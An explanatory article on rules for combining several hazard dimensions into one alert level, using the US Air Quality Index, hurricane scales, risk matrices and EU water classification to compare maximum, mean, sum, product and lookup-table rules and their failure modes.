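# Rules for combining several hazard dimensions into one alert level

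## What an alert level combines and how the result can mislead

People who run warning systems usually measure several things about a hazard and publish one level. An air-quality agency measures ozone, carbon monoxide and fine particles, then announces one number or colour for the day. A weather service forecasts wind, rain and storm surge (seawater pushed ashore by a storm) and puts the hurricane in one category. AI developers face a similar task when they test a model for several dangerous abilities and must decide what safeguards it needs.

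Each measured aspect of the hazard is a *dimension*. The *alert level* is the single category or number that the agency publishes, along with advice or required action. An *aggregation rule* is a function or table that turns several dimension scores into one level. Two agencies with the same readings can rank two days in opposite order if their rules differ, so choosing a rule involves judging which situations are worse.

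### Why agencies publish one level

American cities of the early 1970s reported air pollution in many different ways. *Air pollution indices* (Thom and Ott, 1975) spends more than 160 pages on the indices then in use in the United States and Canada. Cities needed a common index because people with respiratory trouble needed a warning that was uniform across the country and easy to understand, according to *Making an Index*, an early-1980s article from the research institute Resources for the Future. A federal task force designed one in 1976. It converted the day's highest pollution reading in a city into a number from 0 to 500, according to *Uniform air pollution index*, a trade-journal notice. On that scale, 100 stands for the health standard of each pollutant (Polk County, *What is Air Quality Index (AQI)*). Today's Air Quality Index is a revised version of the same scale.

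A single index number does not identify the pollutant that set the level, which is called the *driving dimension*. According to Resources, an index of 150 may mean carbon monoxide in one area and ozone in another. The right response can depend on which pollutant it is. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) quotes the official American advice for high-ozone days, which is to go out in the morning, when ozone is lower. Nitrogen dioxide and particles peak in the rush hour, so the same advice could be poor on a day when one of them drives the index.

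De Leeuw and Mol (2005), in *Air Quality and Air Quality Indices*, found the same loss in European indices. Different pollutants may determine the index from one day to the next, so no value corresponds to a particular mixture or a specific health effect. One remedy is to publish the components as well. Charles (2022), in *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*, repeats an earlier technical report's warning that people may draw simplistic conclusions from composite indices when they read them without the underlying indicators.

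### Parallel hazards and factors of one risk

The word "dimension" covers two quite different things, and people who design alert levels often confuse them.

Ozone and carbon monoxide are *parallel hazards*: either can make people ill without the other. Wind, surge and rain are parallel hazards too. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) cites research that attributes 49% of deaths in US hurricanes to storm surge, 27% to rainfall and 8% to wind. The Saffir-Simpson categories are based on wind speed alone. In 2017 Hurricane Harvey counted as a tropical storm on that scale while it dropped more than 1.5 metres of rain and flooded the Houston area. *Adequately reflecting the severity of tropical cyclones* (Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to argue for a scale that includes all three hazards.

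Likelihood and severity are factors of one risk, because an event does harm only if it can happen and has consequences. GFDRR's *Impact and risk*, a guide from a disaster-reduction facility at the World Bank, likewise treats risk as the chance of an adverse impact, across a range from frequent, mild events to rare, severe ones. The European Union's Joint Research Centre applies the idea to whole countries in its INFORM index. The index multiplies three dimensions (hazard and exposure, vulnerability, and lack of coping capacity), each raised to the power of one third, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero.

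Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, distinguishes two kinds of function for combining inputs. A *conjunctive* function never exceeds its lowest input, so the result can be high only if every input is high, as with a logical AND. A *disjunctive* function never falls below its highest input, so one high input is enough to make the result high, as with a logical OR. Factors of a single risk call for a rule close to AND, while parallel hazards call for one close to OR.

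A designer who is unsure which kind of dimension they have can set it to zero and check whether any harm remains. Many systems contain both kinds. A warning for wind and flood, for example, has a likelihood and a severity for each hazard. The rule should combine likelihood and severity within each hazard before it combines the hazards. Otherwise it may multiply the likelihood of a gale by the severity of a flood that nobody expects.

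Parallel hazards are not always fully independent. Roberts and colleagues note that sulfur dioxide does more harm when particles are present, and that hydrocarbons and nitrogen dioxide react in sunlight to form ozone. Calling pollutants parallel is therefore an approximation, though it is usually good enough for a daily warning.

### Four families of rule on one example

Suppose a hazard has three dimensions, and someone has already converted each to a shared scale. The converted score is a *sub-index*. The *alarm line*, above which somebody has to act, sits at 100. Three situations are enough to separate the main rules:

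- A = (120, 10, 10). One dimension is over the line and the others are negligible.
- B = (70, 70, 70). Everything is elevated and nothing is over the line.
- C = (120, 120, 120). Everything is over the line.

The *worst-dimension rule* takes the highest sub-index. A *weighted composite* adds or averages the scores, giving more weight to dimensions the designer thinks are more important; here the weights are equal. A *product rule* multiplies the scores. In this example it first divides each score by 100, so its alarm line becomes 1. A *lookup table* assigns a level to every combination of categories. The table here gives an alert if one dimension exceeds 100 and a top alert if two or more do.

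| Rule | Alarm line | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 100 | 120 | 70 | 120 |
| Mean | 100 | 46.7 | 70 | 120 |
| Sum | 100 | 140 | 210 | 360 |
| Product of scores divided by 100 | 1 | 0.012 | 0.343 | 1.728 |
| Lookup table | one score over 100 | alert | none | top alert |

No rule puts C below A or B, but the rules differ on which of those two is worse. A is worse under the maximum and the table, and B is worse under the other three. Under the product rule, B scores almost 29 times as high as A. *Air quality indices* (Plaia and Ruggieri, 2011) similarly divides published indices into those that consider the joint effect of pollutants and those that use only the most dangerous one.

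### Eclipsing and ambiguity

*Eclipsing* is an error in which the combined score stays below the alarm line although one dimension is above it. The mean eclipses A, with a score of 46.7, less than half the alarm line, and the product eclipses it far more heavily. *Ambiguity* is the opposite error, in which the combined score passes the alarm line although no dimension does. The sum produces this error for B, where three scores of 70 add up to 210.

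Eclipsing gives people a false sense of security, and ambiguity causes unnecessary alarm. Both terms go back to Wayne Ott, co-author of the 1975 compendium. His book *Environmental indices* (1978) set out a common framework for comparing the behavior of nearly all the environmental indices then in existence. *Decision making with environmental indices* (2005) calls the book seminal and reports continuing doubts among researchers and officials about whether indices are valid at all.

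Ambiguity was a practical problem in early air-pollution indices. In the 1960s, officials in the San Francisco Bay Area introduced Pindex, which expressed each pollutant as a percentage of its harmful level and added the percentages. Roberts and colleagues object that five pollutants at 20% each then score the same as one pollutant at its harmful level.

The mean and the sum are the same rule up to a constant. Raising the sum's alarm line from 100 to 300 gives the same decisions as the mean with its line at 100. The position of the line determines which kind of error occurs. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so with the line at 100 the mean can produce eclipsing but never ambiguity. The sum has the opposite problem at that line, because a sum of non-negative scores cannot fall below its largest member. No line between 100 and 300 avoids both errors for the sum, since A sums to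 140 and B to 210, and any line high enough to prevent an alarm for B also prevents one for A.

More dimensions make this worse. Adding a fourth, harmless score of 10 to A lowers the mean from 46.7 to 37.5. Under the sum, eleven harmless scores of 10 set off the alarm. Swamee and Tyagi (2007), in *Improved Method for Aggregation of Water Quality Subindices*, treat this last effect as a separate fault, *rigidity*, in which extra variables make the overall result look worse than the true condition.

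Under the two definitions, any rule free of both eclipsing and ambiguity sounds the alarm in exactly the cases where the maximum does. Avoiding eclipsing requires an alarm whenever some dimension is over the line, and avoiding ambiguity requires no alarm when none is. The lookup table in the example meets both conditions, so it gives the same answer as the maximum on whether to act in A, B and C. The designer can choose only how to grade situations on the same side of the line.

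All this assumes parallel hazards that do not reinforce one another. If the three numbers in A were instead a likelihood of 120, a severity of 10 and an exposure of 10, a tiny product would be correct and an alarm would be a mistake. Likewise, if three pollutants at 70 worsen one another's effects, the sum's alarm on B may be justified. Whether eclipsing or ambiguity in a rule is an error therefore depends on which kind of input the rule combines.

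How often these faults occur in practice depends on the data. *Enhancing groundwater quality assessment in coastal area*, a 2024 study of the Bhola district in Bangladesh, tested an index that uses a root mean square, a type of average that gives extra weight to large values. It found eclipsing at 11 sites (39%) and ambiguity at three (11%). The study reports that this made no significant difference to the water-quality categories and describes the index as still useful. This is weak evidence that the faults are harmless, because every site was rated "fair", so the categories could hardly show the effect of the errors.

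A yes-or-no count also treats a near miss and a gross failure alike. *Using penalty functions to evaluate aggregation models for environmental indices* (2010) proposes measuring such faults on a continuous scale. In the example, such a scale would distinguish the mean, which puts A at about 47% of its alarm line, from the product, which puts it at 1.2%.

### Compensation and monotone rules

Eclipsing in the mean comes from *compensation*, in which a low score on one dimension offsets a high score on another. Marichal describes it as a feature of functions whose result lies between the lowest and highest inputs, as every average does. With two dimensions at 10, the third can rise to 280 before the mean reaches 100, or to 10,000 under the product rule. Compensation makes little sense for parallel hazards, because low ozone does not help someone breathing carbon monoxide. Taking the maximum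 allows no compensation.

The maximum has a different weakness, which is that it can stay the same when one dimension gets worse. A rule is *monotone* if its level never falls when a dimension gets worse, which is a minimal requirement for a warning. All five rules in the example are monotone as long as no score is negative. A lookup table is monotone only if its author fills it in consistently, since the format allows a worse combination to get a lower level. Marichal distinguishes monotone rules from *strictly increasing* ones, which meet a stronger requirement that the result rise whenever any single input rises. The mean and the sum are strictly increasing, and so is the product unless some other score is zero. The maximum is not, because it is certain to rise only when every input rises.

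The maximum is therefore 120 for both A and C, even though two dimensions rise from 10 to 120 between them. Roberts and colleagues make the same criticism with five pollutants, where (100, 100, 100, 100, 100) and (10, 10, 10, 10, 100) both score 100. In another of their examples, the ranking looks plainly wrong. One policy would produce scores of (25, 25, 301, 25, 25) and another would produce 300 for all five pollutants. The maximum ranks the first as worse and puts it in a higher category because of a one-point difference that could be measurement error.

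The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, the three-hazard scale that Mol and colleagues tested, partly fixes this problem. It rates wind, surge and rain from 1 to 5 and starts from the highest rating. If two hazards tie for the highest rating at category 3 or above, the storm moves up one level. The top level is category 6, for storms with two 5s or a 5 and two 4s. A storm with wind at 4, surge at 5 and rain at 1 is a 5, and the same storm with rain at 5 is a 6. As with the maximum, a low rating on one hazard can't offset a high rating on another. The scale also recovers some of the difference between A and C, though not all of it. With wind at 1 and rain at 4, a storm is a 5 whether surge is 4 or 5.

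## Putting the dimensions on a common scale

A storm scale can compare a surge rating of 4 with a rainfall rating of 4 only because someone has already converted metres of water and millimetres of rain into ratings. The scores in situations A, B and C also depend on such a conversion. This conversion takes as much judgement as choosing the rule, and it limits which rules make sense.

### The Air Quality Index formula

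The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converts each pollutant with a table of *breakpoints*, the measured values at which a pollutant passes from one category to the next. The table is part of a federal regulation, EPA's *Appendix G to Part 58*. Local agencies also have a guide to the calculation, AirNow's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality* (2026), last updated in May 2026. These are the regulation's breakpoints for ozone and for PM2.5, the fine particles that make up soot and smoke:

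| Category | Index | PM2.5, 24-hour (µg/m³) | Ozone, 8-hour (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0–50 | 0.0–9.0 | 0.000–0.054 |
| Moderate | 51–100 | 9.1–35.4 | 0.055–0.070 |
| Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 101–150 | 35.5–55.4 | 0.071–0.085 |
| Unhealthy | 151–200 | 55.5–125.4 | 0.086–0.105 |
| Very Unhealthy | 201–300 | 125.5–225.4 | 0.106–0.200 |
| Hazardous | 301 and above | 225.5 and above | 1-hour readings apply |

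Within a category, the sub-index rises in a straight line from the bottom of the range to the top:

$$I_p = \frac{I_{Hi} - I_{Lo}}{BP_{Hi} - BP_{Lo}} \, (C_p - BP_{Lo}) + I_{Lo}$$

- $I_p$ is the sub-index of pollutant *p*.
- $C_p$ is its measured concentration.
- $BP_{Lo}$ and $BP_{Hi}$ are the breakpoints just below and just above that concentration.
- $I_{Lo}$ and $I_{Hi}$ are the index values that belong to those two breakpoints.

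On a day with PM2.5 at 40 µg/m³ and ozone at 0.060 ppm, the PM2.5 reading falls between 35.5 and 55.4, so its sub-index is (150 − 101) / (55.4 − 35.5) × (40 − 35.5) + 101, which rounds to 112. The ozone reading falls between 0.055 and 0.070, so its sub-index is (100 − 51) / (0.070 − 0.055) × (0.060 − 0.055) + 51, which rounds to 67. The agency publishes the higher of the two, so the day's index is 112, "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups", with PM2.5 as the driving dimension.

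The formula uses a summary concentration, which for ozone is the highest 8-hour average between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. and for particles is the mean from midnight to midnight, according to AirNow-Tech's *AQI Calculations Overview*. The agency then drops the surplus decimals instead of rounding. An ozone value of 0.0709 becomes 0.070 and scores 100, whereas rounding would give 0.071 and a worse category.

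The official worked examples contain errors that can mislead anyone checking their arithmetic against them. The example in Appendix G converts 8-hour ozone of 0.130 ppm to 206, but it uses breakpoints (0.116 and 0.374) that no longer appear in the table above it. The current breakpoints give 226. Ali (2026), in *Correction in of Technical Assistance Document (EPA-454/B-24-002)*, pointed out a smaller error to EPA. The 2024 edition of the guide printed 0.78 where the calculation required 0.078, though its final answer of 126 was correct.

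The formula makes the index look precise throughout, but that precision is justified only at the breakpoints. One extra microgram of PM2.5 adds about 5.6 points in the Good range, 2.5 in the range for sensitive groups and 0.7 in the Unhealthy range. The slopes differ because each category has a fixed number of points while the concentration ranges have different widths, not because anyone claims that a microgram does eight times as much harm on a clean day as on a dirty one.

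Linear interpolation can determine which pollutant drives the index. With PM2.5 at 40.9 and ozone at 0.075, the sub-indices are 114 and 115, so ozone drives the index. If EPA interpolated on a logarithmic scale between the same breakpoints, they would be 117 and 116, and PM2.5 would drive it. The category is the same either way. A difference of a few points within a category is therefore poor evidence about which pollutant is worse.

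### What happens when the breakpoints move

In May 2024 EPA changed the PM2.5 breakpoints. The top of the Good range fell from 12.0 to 9.0 µg/m³, because the agency had tightened the annual health standard to 9. It also lowered the start of Very Unhealthy from 150.5 to 125.5 and the start of Hazardous from 250.5 to 225.5, citing newer evidence on particles and health. EPA's *Final Updates to the Air Quality Index (AQI) for Particulate Matter* (2024) gives both sets of numbers. The formula stayed the same, and so did the rule of publishing the highest sub-index. Applying the formula to four concentrations shows the effect:

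| PM2.5 (µg/m³) | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42, Good | 53, Moderate |
| 40 | 112, Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups | 112, Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups |
| 130 | 189, Unhealthy | 205, Very Unhealthy |
| 230 | 280, Very Unhealthy | 310, Hazardous |

EPA told the public to expect more Moderate days in many areas and said the air was not getting worse. It expected little change in the other categories except during events such as wildfires.

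The new breakpoints can also change which pollutant sets the level. Suppose PM2.5 is at 10 µg/m³ and ozone is at 0.050 ppm, which scores 46. Under the old breakpoints PM2.5 scored 42, so ozone set the level. Under the new ones PM2.5 scores 53 and sets the level instead. A chart of published index values that spans May 2024 therefore reflects both changes in air quality and the change in breakpoints. To compare years, an analyst has to convert all the concentrations with one set of breakpoints.

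The line between a green day and a yellow one depends on law as well as medicine, because the new Good range is based on the 2024 fine particulate standard. The Trump administration asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down that standard, but the judges unanimously refused on June 26, 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*).

### Which arithmetic a scale permits

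Which arithmetic is valid for the dimensions' scores depends on the type of scale. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the standard classification by Stevens. An *ordinal scale* gives order only, like school grades or finishing places in a race. An *interval scale* also has equal units, so differences and sums make sense, as with temperature in Celsius. A *ratio scale* adds a true zero, as with weight or probability, and is the only one of the three on which multiplication and statements like "twice as much" make sense.

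Ratings from 1 to 5 for "very low" to "very high" are usually ordinal, meaning that the numbers only label the steps in order and any other increasing series would do equally well. Krisper lists several numberings for the same five steps, among them 0 to 4 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The table below applies these numberings, and one in which the top step is 20, to two situations. The first, written (1, 5), is at the bottom step on one dimension and the top step on the other. The second, written (3, 3), is at the middle step on both.

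| Numbers for the five steps | Product, (1, 5) against (3, 3) | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 against 9 | 6 against 6 | 5 against 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 against 4 | 4 against 4 | 4 against 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 against 16 | 17 against 8 | 16 against 4 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 20 | 20 against 9 | 21 against 6 | 20 against 3 |

Under the product, (3, 3) is worse in the top two rows, the situations tie in the third, and (1, 5) is worse in the last, even though the hazards are the same in every row. The sum's result also varies, between a tie and a clear lead for (1, 5). The maximum ranks (1, 5) as worse in every row. This holds for any increasing relabelling *f*, because the highest label stays the highest, so max(*f*(a), *f*(b)) = *f*(max(a, b)).

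This protection holds only if both dimensions get the same new labels. Relabeling only the first dimension's steps as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 turns (1, 5) into (2, 5) and (3, 3) into (6, 3), so the maximum now ranks (3, 3) as worse, by 6 to 5. The maximum therefore doesn't depend on the distances between steps, but it does depend on a 3 for wind corresponding to a 3 for flood.

Some ratings convey ratios as well as order. Likelihoods and losses can range over many orders of magnitude, so designers often make each step stand for ten times as much as the one before. Such ratings are logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If a frequency rating of *a* means 10^a events in some period and a severity rating of *b* means a loss of 10^b per event, the expected loss for that period is 10^(a+b).

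If each step in a rating stands for a tenfold increase, multiplying the ratings can put risks in the wrong order. For example, (1, 5) stands for an expected loss of 10^6 and (2, 3) for 10^5, but their products are 5 and 6, which ranks the smaller risk higher. Their sums, 6 and 5, give the right order. Multiplying also ranks (3, 3) above (1, 5), although both add up to 6 and stand for the same expected loss. Engineers nevertheless commonly multiply ordinal ratings, for instance in the risk priority number used to rank possible failures of a product.

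The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds a hazard's ratings for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and difficulty of control (1 to 3). Krisper describes all three scales as logarithmic. A total of 7 gives the mildest of four safety levels and a total of 10 the strictest, while 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management.

Plain addition is exactly right only if one step means the same factor on every dimension, and the published examples for exposure don't define the size of a step precisely. One step covers situations that most drivers meet "a few times a year", and the next covers those an average driver meets once a month or more. Krisper asks where the border between them is, and whether it might be six times a year. The border matters because, by his account, moving a borderline case from the strictest level to the next one down can halve the development effort.

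Mixing types of scale is worse. If severity is logarithmic and exposure is linear, a step in severity multiplies the risk and a step in exposure adds a fixed amount, yet each changes the total by one point. Krisper concludes that organisations should replace ordinal ratings with estimates of real quantities and their uncertainty. This is good advice where those quantities exist. A designer who has only ranks can still use a rule that does no arithmetic, because Krisper objects mostly to arithmetic on ranks.

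### Rankings that survive a change of units

Measured quantities have a milder form of the same problem, since their units are a matter of choice. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which rules are unaffected by that choice. They call an index *meaningful* if its ranking of any two situations stays the same under every permitted change of scale. For a mass, the permitted changes are multiplications by a positive constant, as from kilograms to pounds. For a temperature, they also include shifting the zero, as from Celsius to Kelvin. An index can be meaningful in this technical sense and still be a bad guide to what matters.

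Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives an example with Dutch data. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The plain average falls from 258 to 255, so pollution seems to have fallen. But phosphorus can also be measured by the amount of nitrogen that would overfeed the water to the same degree, which is ten times as large. The phosphorus figures then become 3,060 and 3,100, and the average rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean (the square root of the product) falls with either measure of phosphorus, from 253.5 to 249.0 with the first and from 801.6 to 787.4 with the second.

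If every quantity has a true zero, changing units multiplies every product by the same constant, so the ranking stays the same. The designer only has to multiply the alarm threshold by that constant. The product rule therefore doesn't need a common scale for these quantities, an advantage that was not apparent in the first comparison of the rules.

The reverse is true of temperatures. *Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch 2003), an earlier article for general readers, compares two days in Berlin and New York. The temperatures are 20°C in Berlin and 27.5°C in New York on May 15, and 30°C and 18°C on June 1. June 1 is warmer on average, by 24 to 23.75, and remains so in Fahrenheit, provided that both cities use the same unit. The product ranks May 15 higher in Celsius, by 550 to 540, but ranks June 1 higher in Kelvin, which adds 273.15 to every reading.

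The general results depend on two things: what kind of scale each variable has, and whether the variables can change scale independently. They assume a continuous ranking that doesn't improve when every variable gets worse. The main cases in Welsch are these:

- For variables with a true zero and independent units, such as loads of different pollutants, a geometric mean is meaningful and an arithmetic mean is not.
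- For variables with a movable zero but a shared unit, a weighted arithmetic mean is meaningful.
- For variables with a movable zero and independent units, the only meaningful rankings are "dictatorial", meaning that they follow one variable and ignore the others.

Combining a temperature with a pollutant load, as some water-quality indices do, also leaves only dictatorial rankings.

The last case also applies to ordinal ratings, because stretching and shifting a scale are two of the many ways to relabel its steps. A rule whose result stays the same under every independent relabelling must also stay the same under those two, so it must be dictatorial. If levels on different dimensions can't be compared, then no continuous formula can combine them without depending on the labels.

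People have tried to solve this by *normalising* the data, for example by setting the lowest value on record to 0 and the highest to 1. But a warning system keeps adding to its record, and each new extreme changes the scale. Suppose the particle scale runs from 0 to a record of 100 µg/m³, so a day at 40 scores 0.40 and triggers an alarm set at 0.35. If a wildfire then sets a new record of 400, a day at 40 scores only 0.10 and no longer triggers the alarm. Welsch notes that scoring each reading by its distance from the average has the same weakness. Fixed reference values such as legal standards avoid this drift, though choosing them is always somewhat arbitrary.

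Counting how many dimensions got worse, instead of using their numerical values, doesn't work either, because the results can contradict each other. Welsch follows three pollutants over three periods, with readings of (2, 6, 3), then (4, 4, 4), then (1, 5, 5). Two of the three pollutants rise from the first period to the second, and two rise from the second to the third, so by this count pollution has risen twice. But two of the three are lower in the third period than in the first, so by the same count pollution has fallen overall.

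Dimensions can sometimes be put on a common scale using a scientific conversion factor. A kiloton of phosphorus contributes about as much to eutrophication, the over-enrichment of water with nutrients, as ten kilotons of nitrogen. A eutrophication index can therefore add the two with weights of 10 and 1, whatever the unit of mass. Greenhouse gases have similar conversion factors. No such factor exists between acid rain and eutrophication, and Welsch considers "air pollution" as a whole too vague to have one.

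### What each rule requires

| Rule | Within one dimension | Between dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Order | A given level means the same on each |
| Lookup table | Ordered categories | Nothing in advance |
| Sum or mean | Equal units | A known exchange rate |
| Product | A true zero and equal units | Nothing in advance |

Of the combination rules, the lookup table has the fewest requirements for its inputs. Relabelling the steps from 1 to 5 as A to E doesn't change the level in any cell. But whoever fills in the table still has to decide whether "high wind, low surge" deserves the same level as "low wind, high surge", and makes that judgement separately for each cell instead of once for the whole scale.

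The requirements for multiplying dimensions are the easiest to overlook after a conversion. Concentrations have a true zero, but Air Quality Index scores don't preserve the ratios between them. Doubling PM2.5 from 18 to 36 µg/m³ raises the sub-index from 68 to 102, an increase of only 50%. Multiplying raw concentrations would rank days the same way in any unit, but the ranking from multiplying sub-indices would depend on where EPA set its breakpoints. Adding sub-indices has a similar problem, because one point represents a different amount of pollution in each category.

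For parallel hazards, taking the product of the scores is prone to eclipsing, where low scores on some dimensions hide a high score on another. Taking the maximum avoids this, but requires each level to represent comparable severity on every dimension.

### What "the same level" could mean

A designer could hold at least three things equal across dimensions: the legal standard, the health risk or the action required. The Air Quality Index uses a mixture of these. AI developers who set levels in unrelated domains also have to choose what to hold equal.

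Under EPA's regulation, an index value of 100 corresponds to a legal standard, in most cases the pollutant's short-term standard. When EPA changed the ozone standard to 0.075 ppm, it moved the index value of 100 to that concentration and shifted the concentrations for 50, 150 and 200 in proportion (EPA 2008). The current table puts 100 at 0.070 ppm, so ozone at 0.072 ppm now scores above 100, where it previously scored below.

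Legal standards have the advantage of being public and open to challenge, but they are designed for other purposes. An index value of 50 corresponds to a pollutant's annual standard if it has one, so a single day with PM2.5 at 9.1 µg/m³ falls outside the Good range because it exceeds a limit meant for a year's average. For pollutants without an annual standard, 50 corresponds to half the short-term standard or to the level at which some cautionary advice seems appropriate.

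Agencies can also label the same concentration differently. *Pollutant concentrations for the Daily Air Quality Index (DAQI)* (2025) puts 40 µg/m³ of PM2.5 at level 4 of Britain's index, "Moderate", while the American index labels it "Unhealthy for Sensitive Groups". At 20 µg/m³, the British label is "Low" and the American label is "Moderate". Taking the maximum across pollutants still works within either country, because it only requires each agency to be consistent across its own pollutants, but the same label can refer to different concentrations in the two countries.

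The public probably assumes something closer to equal health risk. EPA aims for this in the higher categories, which reflect more serious effects and a larger share of people affected, but it doesn't always have enough evidence. EPA's *Technical Assistance Document for the Reporting of Daily Air Quality* (2018) explains that the agency tightened the sulfur dioxide standard in 2010 but knew too little to revise the upper end of that pollutant's scale. The lower end therefore uses 1-hour readings and the upper end 24-hour averages. If the hourly peak is high enough for the upper end but the daily average isn't, the guide sets the sub-index at 200. A 200 assigned by this rule can hardly represent the same risk as a 200 for ozone.

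"Equal risk" also does not specify who is at risk. At index values above 100, the group most at risk from carbon monoxide is people with heart disease. For ozone, the groups include people with lung disease, children, older adults and anyone active outdoors. Two pollutants at 120 can therefore endanger very different numbers of people, even if the danger to each person at risk is similar.

For a system that publishes the maximum level, equal required action seems the best of the three. The published level is supposed to trigger a response, and the maximum matches the most demanding response only if each level calls for about equally demanding action on every dimension. A designer can check this by comparing readings that have the same level on different dimensions and asking whether people would get equally strict instructions for each.

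The Air Quality Index does not fully put pollutants on a common scale, because the same value can lead to different advice. At 170 for ozone, the 2018 guidance advised sensitive groups to avoid prolonged or heavy outdoor exertion and everyone else to reduce it. At 170 for carbon monoxide, it advised people with heart disease to limit moderate exertion and stay away from heavy traffic, and it gave no advice for anyone else.

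## Taking the worst dimension

Once every dimension is on a shared scale, even an imperfect one, the simplest rule is to publish the highest score. Most of the jurisdictions in Northstar Air Quality's *Review of international air quality indices* (2020) do this, though Canada combines three pollutants in a single formula. European officials grade rivers and lakes by their worst feature, and OpenAI has graded models by their highest-scoring risk category.

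### The maximum in the Air Quality Index

Under the EPA regulation, American agencies take a maximum at up to three stages when they calculate the daily air quality index. They start from the highest concentration of each pollutant at any monitor in the reporting area. In some areas they calculate two sub-indices for ozone, one from 8-hour and one from 1-hour readings, and keep the higher. The highest sub-index among all the pollutants becomes the index for the day, and the agency names the pollutant responsible.

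How an agency groups the dimensions doesn't affect the maximum, because the maximum of several maxima is the largest number in the whole set. Grouping can change a mean. The mean of 20, 40 and 90 is 50, but an agency that first averages the 20 and the 40, and then averages the result with the 90, gets 60. PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) includes PM2.5, so an agency using a mean would have to decide whether to treat them as one dimension or two. If it uses the maximum, it can count both, as EPA requires.

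EPA also lets agencies leave out a pollutant whose sub-index stays below 50 for a season or year. The omission can't change the day's category, because a sub-index below 50 is in the Good range.

When an agency uses the highest monitor reading, a city's index may reflect conditions in only one neighbourhood. If nine monitors give a sub-index of 60 and the tenth gives 120, the agency publishes 120 for the whole city.

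### Why the maximum avoids both errors

The highest of several scores is above 100 exactly when at least one of them is, so taking the maximum avoids both eclipsing and ambiguity at a shared alarm threshold. The same holds at every other category boundary, such as 150 or 200.

Taking the highest sub-index is the only rule that never puts a day in a higher or lower category than its worst dimension would, wherever the category boundaries are. Suppose the highest sub-index is 120. A rule that gives 130 puts the day in too high a category if there is a boundary at 125. A rule that gives 110 puts it in too low a category if there is a boundary at 115, an error called eclipsing.

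Taking the maximum works only if people should act at the same sub-index value in every dimension. Suppose they should act when the surge sub-index reaches 80, but the designer has set the alarm threshold at 100 for every dimension. A storm with surge at 90 and wind at 50 then gets a level of 90 and triggers no alarm. The combined level hides the dangerous surge, a problem called eclipsing, because the conversion to sub-indices didn't put the surge's action threshold at 100.

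The drawback, as with situations A and C, is that only the worst dimension counts. In EPA's worked example, PM10 is 210 µg/m³ and 8-hour ozone is 0.130 ppm. With the current breakpoints, the sub-indices are 128 for PM10 and 226 for ozone, so the index is 226. If PM10 rose to 372 µg/m³, its sub-index would be 225, enough to make the air "Very Unhealthy" on its own, but the index would still be 226.

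Improvements can also go unrecorded. If a city brought PM10 back down from 372 to 210 and ozone did not change, the index would not change either.

### "One out, all out" in European water law

The European Union's *Directive 2000/60/EC* (2000), known as the Water Framework Directive, lists the features that officials must assess in each body of water, which it calls *quality elements*. For a river, these include water plants, invertebrates that live on the river bed, fish, and the flow of the water. Officials rate each biological element as high, good, moderate, poor or bad.

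Under the "one out, all out" rule, the worst element sets a water body's ecological status. Officials also judge its chemical status as a pass or a fail, and its overall status is the worse of the ecological and chemical statuses. This is equivalent to taking the maximum when higher scores mean worse status.

In 2021, member states reported that only 40% of surface water bodies were in good or high ecological status and only 38% were in good chemical status. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/805* (2026), which amends the water laws, gives these figures and says that widespread old contamination by mercury and similar pollutants masks some positive trends in chemical status. Mercury stays in the environment for a long time, so a river can get cleaner in every other respect and still fail to reach good chemical status.

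That contamination is real, so the failing result is correct, even if the rule hides progress elsewhere. Another criticism is that the rule also fails waters that are fine, because measurements contain errors and the rule uses the worst result.

### How false alarms grow with the number of dimensions

Ellis (2007), in *Combining Multiple Quality Elements and Defining Spatial Rules for WFD Classification*, works through this problem for the Environment Agency, the regulator for England and Wales. Suppose officials fail an element only when they are 95% confident that it is below good. An element that lies exactly on the boundary then has a 5% chance of failing by accident. If each of *n* elements has a false-alarm rate *p*, and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

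$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With six elements and *p* = 0.05, the chance that none fails by accident is 0.95⁶, or 73.5%, so the chance of a false overall alarm is 26.5%. With 14 elements, the chance of a false alarm exceeds 50%.

The size of the problem depends a lot on how officials treat uncertainty and how close the water's true condition is to the boundary. The table applies the formula to three cases. Taking a reading "at face value" means failing an element whenever its measured value is below the boundary, with no allowance for error. A *standard error* is the typical size of the sampling error. The last column assumes normally distributed errors.

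| Elements | Face value, exactly on the boundary | 95% confidence, exactly on the boundary | 95% confidence, one standard error inside good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14.3% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 22.6% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 98.4% | 26.5% | 2.4% |

The 26.5% figure applies to a water body that is borderline on all six elements at once, which must be rare. A modest margin on each element lowers it to 2.4%. But a system that doesn't allow for noise in its readings will nearly always raise an alert for a borderline case.

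The overall error rate also depends on how often the elements' errors coincide. If each of the six elements has a 5% error rate, the overall rate ranges from 5%, when one bad sample throws off all six together, to 30%, the sum of the six rates, when the errors never coincide.

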